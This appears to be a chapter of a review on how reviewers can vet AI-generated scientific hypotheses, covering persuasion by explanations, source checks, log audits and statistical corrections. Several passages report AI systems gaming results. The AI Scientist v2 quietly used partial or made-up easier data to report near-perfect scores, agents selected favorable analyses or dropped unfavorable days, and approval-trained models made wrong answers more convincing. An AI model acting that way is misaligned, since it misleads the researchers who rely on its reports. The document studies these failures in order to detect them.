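Health surveys contain thousands of pairs of variables that could plausibly be linked. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), whose data anyone can use, aims to recruit about 10,000 people every two years, and its latest round has more than 700 variables. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) identified 341 papers from about ten years that followed the same formula of linking one NHANES variable to one health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in 2024 by early October. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools and paper mills, which sell manuscripts to researchers, account for much of the growth, though the counts can't show how any particular paper was written.

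Depression was the condition studied most often. Twenty-eight papers each reported a significant association between it and a predictor, such as vitamin C in the diet, cadmium in the blood or an overactive bladder. None corrected for the number of associations that other teams were testing in the same data. When Suchak and colleagues applied one such correction to all 28 associations, 13 remained significant. Two of the papers were about physical activity, and the association remained significant in only one of them.

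The other 15 associations aren't necessarily false. The 13 that passed the correction may not be causal, since depression could make people less active rather than the reverse, and correcting for chance doesn't rule out common causes. The correction may also have been too lenient, because it counted only the 28 published associations, and researchers may have tested many more without publishing the results.

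Researchers can also run extra tests by changing which years of data they include. Fourteen of the papers studied an index of inflammation calculated from blood counts, and ten of these used only some of the available years. Two linked the index to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had data from 1999 to 2020. A researcher could try several ranges and report only the one with the lowest p-value, without disclosing the other tests. Suchak and colleagues could not tell which teams, if any, had done this.

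Vitamin D was one of the predictors that lost significance. A mechanism linking it to depression would be easy to write, since the brain has vitamin D receptors. But *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) points to a more thorough analysis of NHANES, in which the association disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and whether people could reliably get enough food. Poor diet could plausibly cause both low vitamin D and depression. Maupin and colleagues found three papers that reported the simple association, and other researchers had cited those papers 15 times as often as the thorough analysis.

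This matters for AI systems that build hypotheses from published papers. A program that searched the literature on depression would find three papers in favor of vitamin D and one against. It could then use the association as a bridge in an A–B–C argument, and its citations would be real and correctly reported. The problem now extends well beyond NHANES. The GRADE Working Group (2026), which develops methods for rating medical evidence, cites an estimate that excess papers made up roughly half of the 2025 output from the nine most affected datasets.

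### When a mechanism is real evidence

Scientists have good reasons to value mechanisms, and many true explanations came after the facts they explain. Novy-Marx and Velikov give the example of Isaac Newton, who according to legend thought of gravity after watching an apple fall. Gravity would have had little support if it had explained only falling apples, but it also explained the tides and the motion of the planets. Novy-Marx and Velikov therefore suggest judging economic stories partly by the predictions they make beyond the pattern they were written to explain.

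A risky prediction, one that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong, is strong evidence for the explanation when it comes true. Suppose that ripasudil makes cultured cells engulf more material, and that the proposed explanation is that it blocks rho kinase. Then a chemically unrelated drug that blocks rho kinase should do the same, and ripasudil should not have this effect in cells that lack the enzyme. Suppose also that both results would occur together 80% of the time if the explanation were right and 10% of the time if it were wrong. Observing both would then have a likelihood ratio of 8, which would raise the explanation's probability from 10% to 47%. A vague prediction, such as that ripasudil will "affect" the cells, is weak evidence because it would probably come true even if the explanation were wrong.

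An explanation is also more convincing if the researchers committed to it before seeing the data, because they couldn't have fitted it to the result. Pavlidis and colleagues recommend listing candidate genes before scanning for selection. Suppose researchers list 40 genes that help flies survive the cold, on a chromosome with 2,000 genes. A scan that picked 50 genes at random would include one from the list on average, and would include five or more less than once in 200 tries. Five matches would therefore be good evidence, provided that the 40 genes aren't clustered together. If the researchers had instead looked up the 50 genes afterward, they could have counted a link to cold, light, starvation, infection or anything else that differs between Africa and Europe as a match.

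Committing to a theory in advance helps less when the theory is vague. A theory that predicts only whether a signal will raise or lower returns has about a 50% chance of being right by luck, so a correct prediction has a likelihood ratio of at most 2. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present slides on an AI agent that proposes stock signals and then tests them. They report that 159 of its 280 proposals were statistically significant in the expected direction. Only 38 of these were independent of one another, about six to nine passed the stricter modern filters, and two survived every test.

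It is also hard to know whether a language model's theory came before the data. The agent proposed each signal before testing it, but the tests used historical stock prices, and the model may have learned from published papers which signals worked in those years. A fairer test would use returns from after the model's training ended.

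## How an explanation changes a reviewer's verdict

An explanation could make reviewers better at telling true claims from false ones (a higher d′), more willing to accept claims in general (a lower c), or both. To find out which, researchers have to measure how often people accept true claims and false claims, with and without an explanation. The closest experiments used exam questions, puzzles and AI predictions instead of scientific hypotheses.

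### Why mechanisms satisfy people

In 1995 Woo-kyoung Ahn and colleagues found that people investigating the cause of an event mostly asked about mechanisms that could have produced it, and less often about what it tended to occur with. Derek Koehler concluded in a 1991 review of experiments that people become more confident in a claim when they explain why it might be true or imagine that it is. A reviewer who traces a drug's effect from enzyme to cell to disease does something similar. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people also prefer explanations that are longer, that have more causes, or that add an uninformative label for the thing they explain.

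In a 2008 experiment, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological phenomena, each with either a good explanation or a bad, circular one. Some explanations also included facts about the brain that were irrelevant to the argument. According to the review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, these facts made the bad explanations more satisfying but not the good ones. *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that people choosing directly between a good explanation and a bad one usually picked the good one, unless only the bad one mentioned the brain. The irrelevant facts therefore made good and bad explanations harder to tell apart.

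Evidence for the effect is mixed. Scurich and Shniderman (2014) wrote in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* that attempts to replicate it had largely failed. In their own experiments, people called a brain study sound when its result agreed with their beliefs and criticized the same study when it didn't. Weisberg and two colleagues later found the effect again, mainly for bad explanations, and neither length nor jargon accounted for it. All these experiments measured how people rated explanations or evidence, so they can't show how often people accept a false claim.

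### Persuasion by an assistant that was always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured acceptance directly in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. In the first two experiments, people got 49% right, no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. They knew it only as "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

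In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and Jones and colleagues counted how many people changed their answer.

In the first two experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question the participant had felt unsure about. In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. A model that had been right four times persuaded 95% of them on the fifth question, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded 61%, even though participants rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7. In the second experiment, participants did not learn the correct answers, and the model's record made no difference. The model that had been right persuaded 90% of them, and the one that had been wrong persuaded 89%.

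The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test of the model's persuasiveness. The fifth question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model always argued for a false answer. Instead of having a conversation, some participants saw only a message stating which answer was correct. The table shows how many switched to the false answer.

| Model's record on the first four questions | Argument, participants given the correct answers | Argument, no correct answers given | Bare message, participants given the correct answers | Bare message, no correct answers given |
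|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

People who never learned the correct answers followed a model that had made four bad arguments in a row 48% of the time and one that had been consistently right 38% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who did learn them became much more skeptical of the model that had been wrong, but they also trusted the other one too much, and two thirds of them gave up a correct answer because a model with a perfect record argued against it. People vetting hypotheses are usually in the first group's position, because the decisive test of a link may be years away.

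The table also shows that when no one gave participants the correct answers, fewer than one in five switched to the false answer after a message without an argument, while more than twice as many switched after a message with one.

Yet arguments also helped people discriminate, at least on questions where they already held a confident opinion. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, among people who disagreed with the model and never learned the answers, 81% switched when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. With bare messages, 25% switched to the true answer and 32% to the false one. Converting these rates gives a d′ of about 0.93 and a c of −0.41 for arguments, compared with a d′ slightly below zero and a c of 0.57 for bare messages. So the arguments made people both readier to accept an answer and better at judging it. (The comparison is exploratory,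 and the true and false arguments went to different people.)

This advantage for the truth depended on how confident people were in their first answer. Jones and colleagues pooled the four experiments and estimated that people who were 90% confident were 17 percentage points more likely to switch to a true answer than to a false one. For people who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point, a d′ of almost zero. Jones and colleagues suggest that unsure people lack the knowledge needed to spot a falsehood. A reviewer judging a link that no one has studied may well be closer to the unsure group.

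People who were unsure also became far too confident after the conversation. In the first experiment, average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

The fourth experiment compared the model with human advisors, who were other participants with the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. On the last question, human advisors persuaded 65% of people when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, while the model persuaded 78% and 63%. Human advisors were thus about 2 times as likely to persuade when arguing for the truth, compared with about 1.2 times for the model, so a successful argument was better evidence of the truth when it came from a person. One would expect this if fluent writers can make a good case for almost anything, but the difference between the two ratios could be due to chance.

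None of the participants were experts vetting claims in their own field. The first three experiments used undergraduates, the fourth used adults recruited online, and no one earned more for correct answers. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject did answer its questions more accurately, but they were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about specialists. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade. The experimenters also told the models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, to defend an assigned side. A system that proposes hypotheses isn't normally told to defend a falsehood, though it does argue for whatever it has proposed.

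### When explanations improved accuracy

The best evidence that explanations can help comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 80 science and engineering students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Every student saw an AI's answer to each question, and the researchers chose the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw the AI's explanations, a third also saw a human expert's explanations, and a fourth also saw the probability that the AI gave to each option.

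| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The students who read the AI's explanations beat both the other groups and the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time. A lower decision criterion can't explain this result. If the students had merely become readier to agree, they would have corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes, but they corrected more. They still failed to correct 52.5% of them. (That isn't quite a false acceptance rate, since a student could reject the AI's answer and choose another wrong one.)

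The size of the improvement is uncertain because each group had only 20 students. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for the correction of errors, so one is probably a mistake.

The explanations may have helped because an LSAT question contains everything the reader needs to check them. An argument for a wrong answer has to misstate the passage or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow, and the student can look for either error by rereading. Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one study, 27 students answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, but only the explanation raised the students' confidence.

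A scientific hypothesis is partly like the logic questions, because a reviewer can see from the text alone that an argument skips a step or moves from "associated with" to "causes". But whether blocking rho kinase makes human retinal cells swallow more debris depends on the cells, so a reviewer can't settle it by rereading the explanation.

### Other experiments with AI advice

In other studies, explanations have mostly increased agreement with the AI without improving accuracy. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. All of them saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI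 significantly more often than no explanation did, but explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, even though participants learned after each judgment whether they had been right. The extremely persuasive explanations increased reliance less than the neutral ones, perhaps because people didn't find them convincing.

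*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them. If everyone who didn't override wrong advice accepted it, c fell from −0.39 to −0.49 and d′ rose from 0.27 to 0.35. The rise in d′ could easily be due to chance, and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

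The largest collection of human data is in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which calculates d′ and c from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of 0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take any advice. Jones and colleagues' participants who got bare messages were similarly reluctant.

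Four of the datasets also tested explanations, in more than 50,000 further decisions. Berger and colleagues thought explanations might raise d′ and lower c, but found no clear overall pattern in either. In one of the four datasets, 116 dermatologists were no more accurate with the AI's diagnosis and an explanation than with the diagnosis alone. However, most explanations in these datasets highlighted words or parts of an image, which is very different from a page of argument about a disease mechanism.

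Sources may help a skeptical reader more than explanations do. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. In a fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to rely more on its explanations.

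### A clearer separation, in AI judges

The study that most clearly separates the two effects used AI models as judges, not people. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test called JUPE, in which a model sees an image, such as a medical scan or a chart, with a question about it and a proposed answer, and judges whether the answer is correct. The main set has 84 right answers and 96 wrong ones. Cai and colleagues changed only the explanation given with each answer, so any change in the verdict had to come from the explanation. The table gives the averages for 14 models.

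| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| Ordinary justification | 87.4% | 70.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% |

An ordinary justification lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points. It shifted the average criterion by −0.39, well beyond what chance would explain, while d′ showed no clear change. The judges accepted more wrong answers but also more right ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points and showed almost none of this effect.

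Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasive techniques, including threats and compliments, but the arguments with the most rhetoric misled the judges no more than those with the least. To mislead the judges, an explanation had to support the particular answer. Generic text about "key visual elements" made them slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made them much stricter. Even when a judge had rated an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time when given a plausible explanation.

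Knowing the right answer only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations. On 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly by themselves, but explanations reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers on the main set when they saw explanations, though Luna became more accepting on a separate set of images. The effect was largest in the open-weight models, and the test didn't include the strongest current models, so the effect may be smaller in the best judges available now.

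### What a lower criterion does to a list of links

People may shift by more or less than these models did, but a shift of −0.39 gives an idea of what is at stake. Take the reviewer from the BrainBench calculation, with a d′ of 0.47 and a neutral criterion, who accepts 59% of true links and 41% of false ones. If explanations lower c to −0.39 and leave d′ alone, the new rates are

H = Φ(0.235 + 0.39) ≈ 73%
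F = Φ(−0.235 + 0.39) ≈ 56%

Out of 1,000 links, of which 100 are true, the reviewer now accepts 73 true links and 504 false ones, instead of 59 and 369. This gives the funder 149 more links to test, of which 14, or about 9%, are true. That is slightly worse than picking links at random from the original list. A funder who tracked only the share of accepted links that are true would notice little, because it falls from 14% to 13%.

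If explanations make every link more convincing by the same amount, reviewers can correct for this by requiring more support before accepting a link. A funder who ranks the proposals and pays for the top five doesn't need this correction, because adding the same amount to every proposal's appeal doesn't change the order.

In practice, some proposals come with better explanations than others, and then ranking doesn't help. Suppose the same reviewer compares a true link that has no explanation with a false link that has one. The true link's average lead of 0.47 shrinks to 0.08, so the reviewer picks it

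Φ(0.08/√2) ≈ 52%

of the time, instead of 63%. The reviewer is no worse at judging links, but the quality of the writing has nearly canceled out what the reviewer knows. A laboratory that compares a colleague's two-line suggestion with a polished page from an AI system is making this kind of comparison.

A more serious problem arises if false links get more convincing explanations and true links don't. Developers often train language models on people's approval of their answers, and a wrong answer gets as much approval as a right one if the person can't tell them apart. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the effect of such training on models that are long out of date. After the training, people who had limited time to check the model's answers approved more of the wrong ones, although the model had not become better at the task. When only the false acceptance rate rises, d′ falls. A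 stricter reviewer could bring the false acceptances back down, but only by rejecting more of the true links.

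## Checking a link's sources and testing it against chance

A reviewer who distrusts a polished explanation can check the papers it cites and test the data it explains. The papers come first because checking them usually takes hours, while testing the data requires a statistician and often takes longer. Before doing either, the reviewer needs a claim that a check could contradict.

### Writing the claim so that it could fail

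*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothesis as a relation between variables in a given context. In "Gene VAV1 regulates IL2 production in immune tissue", the variables are the gene and the production of interleukin-2 (IL-2), a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The relation is "regulates" and the context is immune tissue. A reader who tries to identify these parts in an AI system's claim can see whether it is too vague to test, as "Ripasudil is promising for macular degeneration" is.

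The reviewer should also write down what the data would look like if the link were false, and how far the real data must differ from that to count as support. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025), which reanalyzes three hypotheses from Kosmos, recommends setting this threshold for each claim and then sorting the claims into supported, refuted and inconclusive. The inconclusive category matters because a test with very little data can fail to support a true link.

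### Checking each step against its source

Next, the reviewer splits the argument into steps small enough for a single source to support. For each step, the reviewer opens the cited paper and asks:

- Does the paper exist, and is it the one that the citation describes?
- Does it report an effect in the direction that the argument needs?
- Did the researchers study patients, animals or cells, and are they like the ones in the claim?
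- What dose did they use, and could a patient safely get that much?
- How large was the effect, how many subjects were there, and has anyone repeated the study?

In the ripasudil argument, the step from blocking rho kinase to more swallowing does fairly well on the first three questions. But Robin's search found only one paper for it, and someone would still have to compare the concentration in the dish with the concentration that reaches the back of a patient's eye. The step from more swallowing to slower disease is weaker because it has no evidence from patients.

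The writer chose the cited papers, so the reviewer has to search separately for contrary findings. The reviewer can start by searching for both ends of the link together with phrases like "no effect" or "did not improve". For vitamin D and depression, such a search would turn up the more thorough analysis in which the association disappeared. Trial registries also list trials with unpublished results. Finding no contrary results is only mildly reassuring, since negative results often stay unpublished.

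### Why a chain is weaker than its steps

When experts audited Kosmos's reports, they confirmed 82% of the statements drawn from the literature. Suppose that each step in an argument is that reliable and that errors are independent. The probability that all *n* steps are right is then 0.82ⁿ:

two steps: 0.82² ≈ 67%
three steps: 0.82³ ≈ 55%
five steps: 0.82⁵ ≈ 37%

A reader who finds every step fairly convincing can easily miss this and come away with about 80% confidence in the whole argument.

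Errors in different steps may not be independent. Suppose each step in a three-step chain is right 82% of the time. If the steps are only ever wrong together, because of a mistake such as confusing two genes with similar names, the whole chain is also right 82% of the time. If no two steps are ever wrong together, it is right only 46% of the time. These figures apply only to the argument for the link. The link can be false even if every step is right, because the steps may hold in different patients or at different doses. It can also be true if the argument fails, since a drug may work by a route no one has thought of.

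A reviewer's time is best spent on the weakest step, because confirming it raises the chain's probability the most. Suppose a reviewer thinks that three steps are 95%, 90% and 50% likely to be right, which makes the chain 43% likely. Confirming the strongest step raises this only to 45%, while confirming the weakest raises it to 86%. An AI system's explanation may put most of its citations on steps that no one doubts, so the number of references is a poor guide to which step to check first.

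### KnowHD, an automated source check

Xiong and colleagues, who built the TruthHypo questions about chemicals, genes and diseases, also built a program called KnowHD that checks the reasoning behind each answer. A language model first splits the hypothesis and its reasoning into single claims. For each claim, KnowHD searches for medical papers that share its key terms and looks up the things it mentions in a database of known relations. A language model then judges whether this material fully supports the claim. The score, called groundedness, is

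groundedness = supported claims / all claims

Well-grounded hypotheses were right more often. On questions linking chemicals to genes, GPT-4o-mini was right 61.0% of the time when it had both papers and the database to work from, and 72.8% of the time when its hypothesis had a groundedness score above 80%. The odds of being right were thus about 1.7 times higher for high-scoring hypotheses. If the same multiplier applied to a list on which 10% of the links were true, a high-scoring link would have a 16% chance of being true.

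Xiong and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write five hypotheses for each question and kept the best-grounded one. With both kinds of help, accuracy was 63.4%, compared with about 60% for a single answer. When the model worked from memory, choosing its most common answer was slightly more accurate (61.9%) than choosing the best-grounded one (59.8%).

The score depends on which sources KnowHD searches. For the chemical and gene hypotheses that GPT-4o-mini wrote from memory, KnowHD found support for 45% of the claims when it searched the database, 67% when it searched papers and 74% when it searched both. The reasoning was the same each time, so a low score can mean that the evidence was in a source that KnowHD didn't search.

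A more serious problem for vetting is that groundedness is an average. An argument with nine textbook facts and one unsupported claim scores 90%, even if the conclusion depends entirely on that claim. Reviewers should read the list of unsupported claims before the score. KnowHD also finds its own papers for each claim, so it doesn't test whether the writer's citations are real or accurate. Its score counts only support, and it doesn't search separately for papers that disagree.

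To test whether groundedness helps with free-form hypotheses, Xiong and colleagues assembled 54 pairs, each with one well-grounded hypothesis (average groundedness score 84%) and one poorly grounded hypothesis (41%) from the same background text. Two experts picked the hypothesis in each pair that they thought more likely to be true. They chose the well-grounded one 59.3% of the time and agreed with each other 80% of the time. The published p-value is 0.027, but it appears to come from a one-sided test that counts the chosen and rejected hypotheses as separate observations. If 59.3% means 32 of the 54 pairs, and each pair counts once, the two-sided p-value is about 0.22, so the preference could easily be due to chance.

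No one tested the hypotheses, so even a clear preference would have shown only what the experts believed. Like KnowHD, experts may also favor a hypothesis because it resembles what is already in the literature.

A well-grounded claim can still be false because published papers can mislead, as the early studies of estrogen and Alzheimer's disease did. A true hypothesis can also seem poorly grounded. No paper has stated a new link, so some of the reasoning behind it may have no published support.

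### What a finished paper leaves out

Source checking works on what the writer included. If an AI system ran forty analyses and wrote up one, its citations can all be correct and its report badly misleading. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, measured how much difference it makes to see the records of the work as well as the paper. (Ziming Luo is not the Luo who led the BrainBench study.)

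Luo and colleagues studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that design machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results. The systems had to find a method for learning a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings of colored shapes. They invented this puzzle so that it could not have appeared in any model's training data.

The auditor was a language model that followed written rules to judge, yes or no, whether a project had each type of flaw. The flaws were choosing unsuitable test datasets, letting test data leak into training, choosing misleading measures of success, reporting only the best results, and replacing or altering the data without saying so. For each flaw, as many projects had it as didn't, so guessing would be right half the time. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the paper, and 81.5% of the time when it also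 had the logs and code.

An earlier version of the study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), names the auditor as a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and gives more detail on four of the flaws. It reports lower overall accuracies, 51.4% and 74.0%.

| Auditor's material | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | d′ | Chance of a flaw after a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
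| Paper only | 47.0% | 44.3% | 0.07 | 49% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 1.31 | 24% |

In the last column, half of all projects are assumed to have the flaw, as in the test. A clean verdict based on the paper barely changed the probability of a flaw, while one based on the records halved it.

In one experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the correct answers in the test data, so a sound method could not be expected to score much above 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. The researchers found that it had often used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset. The finished papers did not always disclose this, but anyone who opened the code could see which data had been used.

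The 81.5% accuracy doesn't measure how well human auditors would do, and it may overstate how well the program would do elsewhere. Luo and colleagues planted some of the flaws by editing the projects, and they told the auditor exactly what to look for. They describe the auditor as a set of rules for finding particular faults, which might miss new ones or anything not recorded in the logs.

### Three Kosmos hypotheses and thousands of random ones

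Once the sources and records check out, the reviewer can test whether chance would produce the same result. This test uses a null model, which involves repeating the analysis many times on data or choices in which the claimed link plays no part. Nusrat and Nusrat did this for hypotheses that Kosmos had drawn from public data on radiation and cancer. They kept the patients and cells the same but replaced the genes in Kosmos's hypotheses with random ones.

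| Kosmos's claim | Sample | Result | Random choices that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of five DNA-damage genes predicts the response to radiation | 4 cell lines | ρ = −0.40 | 75.6% |
| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | 16 cell lines | r = 0.23 | 34.1% |
| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group | 16 cell lines | r = 0.70 | 0.39% |
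| Twelve genes predict whose prostate cancer returns sooner (ranking of patients) | 248 patients | concordance 0.613 | 1.66% |
| The same twelve genes (size of the difference in risk) | 248 patients | hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |

The first claim was that cells with more active DNA-repair machinery respond more strongly to radiation. Nusrat and Nusrat averaged the activity of Kosmos's five genes before radiation and compared it with the response of nine genes controlled by p53, a protein that helps damaged cells stop dividing or die. Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical), was −0.40. Of 10,000 random sets of five genes, 75.6% gave a correlation at least that far from zero, so Kosmos's genes did no better than randomly chosen genes.

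Four cell lines are too few to refute this hypothesis, though Nusrat and Nusrat call it refuted. There are only 24 ways to rank four things, and 18 of them (75%) give a ρ at least 0.40 from zero. A perfect match or reversal would occur by chance in two of the 24 (8.3%), so no result from these data could have passed a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. The link is unsupported, and a reviewer should record it as "inconclusive".

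The claims about OGT and CDO1 came from breast cancer cells. Nusrat and Nusrat took the 250 genes whose response to radiation varied most between cell lines, grouped those that behaved alike, and measured how strongly each cell line turned one group down and another up. They then checked whether the activity of OGT or CDO1 before radiation predicted the strength of this response. About a third of 10,000 random genes predicted it as well as OGT did, but only 39 did as well as CDO1. A reader of Kosmos's report would have seen two genes from the same analysis, with CDO1 much better supported than OGT.

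The twelve-gene signature passed one test against random signatures and failed another. Its concordance was 0.613, meaning that in 61.3% of comparable pairs of patients, the one with the higher score had the earlier recurrence. Chance would give 50%, and only 1.66% of 5,000 random signatures did as well as Kosmos's. Its hazard ratio was 2.46, meaning that each extra point on the score was associated with about two and a half times the risk of recurrence at any given time. An ordinary statistical test gave this a p-value of 0.007, but 37.4% of the random signatures had an effect at least as large.

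A small p-value for a gene signature is weak evidence that those particular genes matter, because the ordinary p-value only compares the signature with a score unrelated to recurrence. Testing against random signatures compares it with other sets of twelve genes, many of which also carry some information, for example because they reflect how fast the tumor is growing. Nusrat and Nusrat cite a 2011 study by David Venet and colleagues, who found that most random gene signatures were significantly associated with outcomes in breast cancer.

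The failed test is also harder to interpret than the one the signature passed, because a hazard ratio depends on the scale of the score. If a random signature's scores barely differ between patients, one point is a large difference on that scale, and the hazard ratio can be large even if the signature ranks patients no better. Putting all the scores on a common scale would fix this, but Nusrat and Nusrat don't report doing so. Their verdict that the signature is plausible but uncertain seems fair.

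The reanalysis has limits that Nusrat and Nusrat mostly acknowledge. They used the data that Kosmos had already analyzed, so a chance pattern in those data would appear in both analyses. They also treated genes as interchangeable. The activity of genes that work together rises and falls together, so the average of twelve related genes varies more between patients than the average of twelve random ones. Comparing a related set with random sets can therefore make its result look more unusual than it is. A fairer comparison would use sets whose genes are as closely related as those in the original. Three hypotheses are also too few to establish how often Kosmos is right, and a stronger correlation than random genes produce doesn't show that the gene causes anything.

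### Counting the hypotheses that the AI discarded

A result that chance would produce once in 256 tries, such as CDO1's (p = 0.0039), is impressive if it came from one try. If someone tests *m* false links at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95ᵐ

which is already 64% for 20 links.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Nusrat and Nusrat's table has five results, so each would need a p-value below 0.05/5 = 0.01. CDO1 meets this threshold, but the signature's ranking of patients (p = 0.0166) does not.

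A more lenient method, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with *k* × 0.05/*m*. It accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold. Here the thresholds begin 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, so both CDO1 and the signature's ranking pass. This method limits the expected share of accepted links that are false, which is usually what a funder cares about when choosing several links to pursue. Bonferroni's correction instead limits the chance of accepting even one false link.

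But five is the number of tests that Nusrat and Nusrat ran. The correction should use the number of genes that Kosmos tried before it chose CDO1, a count their paper doesn't give. CDO1 passes Bonferroni's correction only if Kosmos tried at most 12 genes. If it scanned all of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes, and they behaved like the random sample, we would expect about 78 to do as well as CDO1. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that knowledge from the literature may have guided Kosmos to the gene, which would justify a milder correction, but Kosmos's logs would be better evidence of how it chose the gene.

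Attempts are harder to count when their number depends on how the results look. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps a company's staff compare versions of a product. In some sessions, the agent recommended questionable ways to get a positive result, such as removing readings from unfavorable days. Analysts' working hours used to limit this kind of search, but an agent can run each extra comparison with almost no extra work. The company now audits finished sessions for searches across measures or dates, exclusions added afterward, and experiments extended after someone saw the results.

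*Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that leading agents refused to select favorable analyses in one setting but made such selections in up to 100% of their analyses in another, so good behavior in one project doesn't guarantee it in the next. The paper proposes rerunning the agent on many random portions of the data to measure how likely it is to choose a particular analysis when that analysis happens to look good. The statistics can then account for that tendency.

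Two honest analysts can also reach opposite conclusions from the same data because many analytical choices are defensible. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) produced such disagreement among AI agents just by giving them different personas. On an immigration dataset that 42 teams of human researchers had also analyzed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of researchers with different ideologies. The paper proposes having agents run and record many reasonable analyses, then judging a reported result by where it falls among them. If a link appears in only two of a hundred reasonable analyses, a reviewer should give it little weight, even if nothing is wrong with those two.

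### Negative controls

A negative control can detect a common cause, which none of these corrections can do. The researcher repeats the analysis on an outcome that the suspected common cause could affect but the proposed cause could not. Suppose that women who took estrogen had less Alzheimer's disease and also fewer car accidents. Estrogen is unlikely to prevent car accidents, so the second result would suggest that these women were more cautious or better off to begin with, which could also explain the first.

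The control has to share the suspected bias. Comparing car accident rates might reveal differences in caution or income, but it wouldn't help much in checking whether doctors avoided giving estrogen to women who already had memory problems. A reviewer therefore needs to identify the suspected common cause first, then choose a control that it would affect. If the control shows no effect, the reviewer can worry less about that cause, but not about others.

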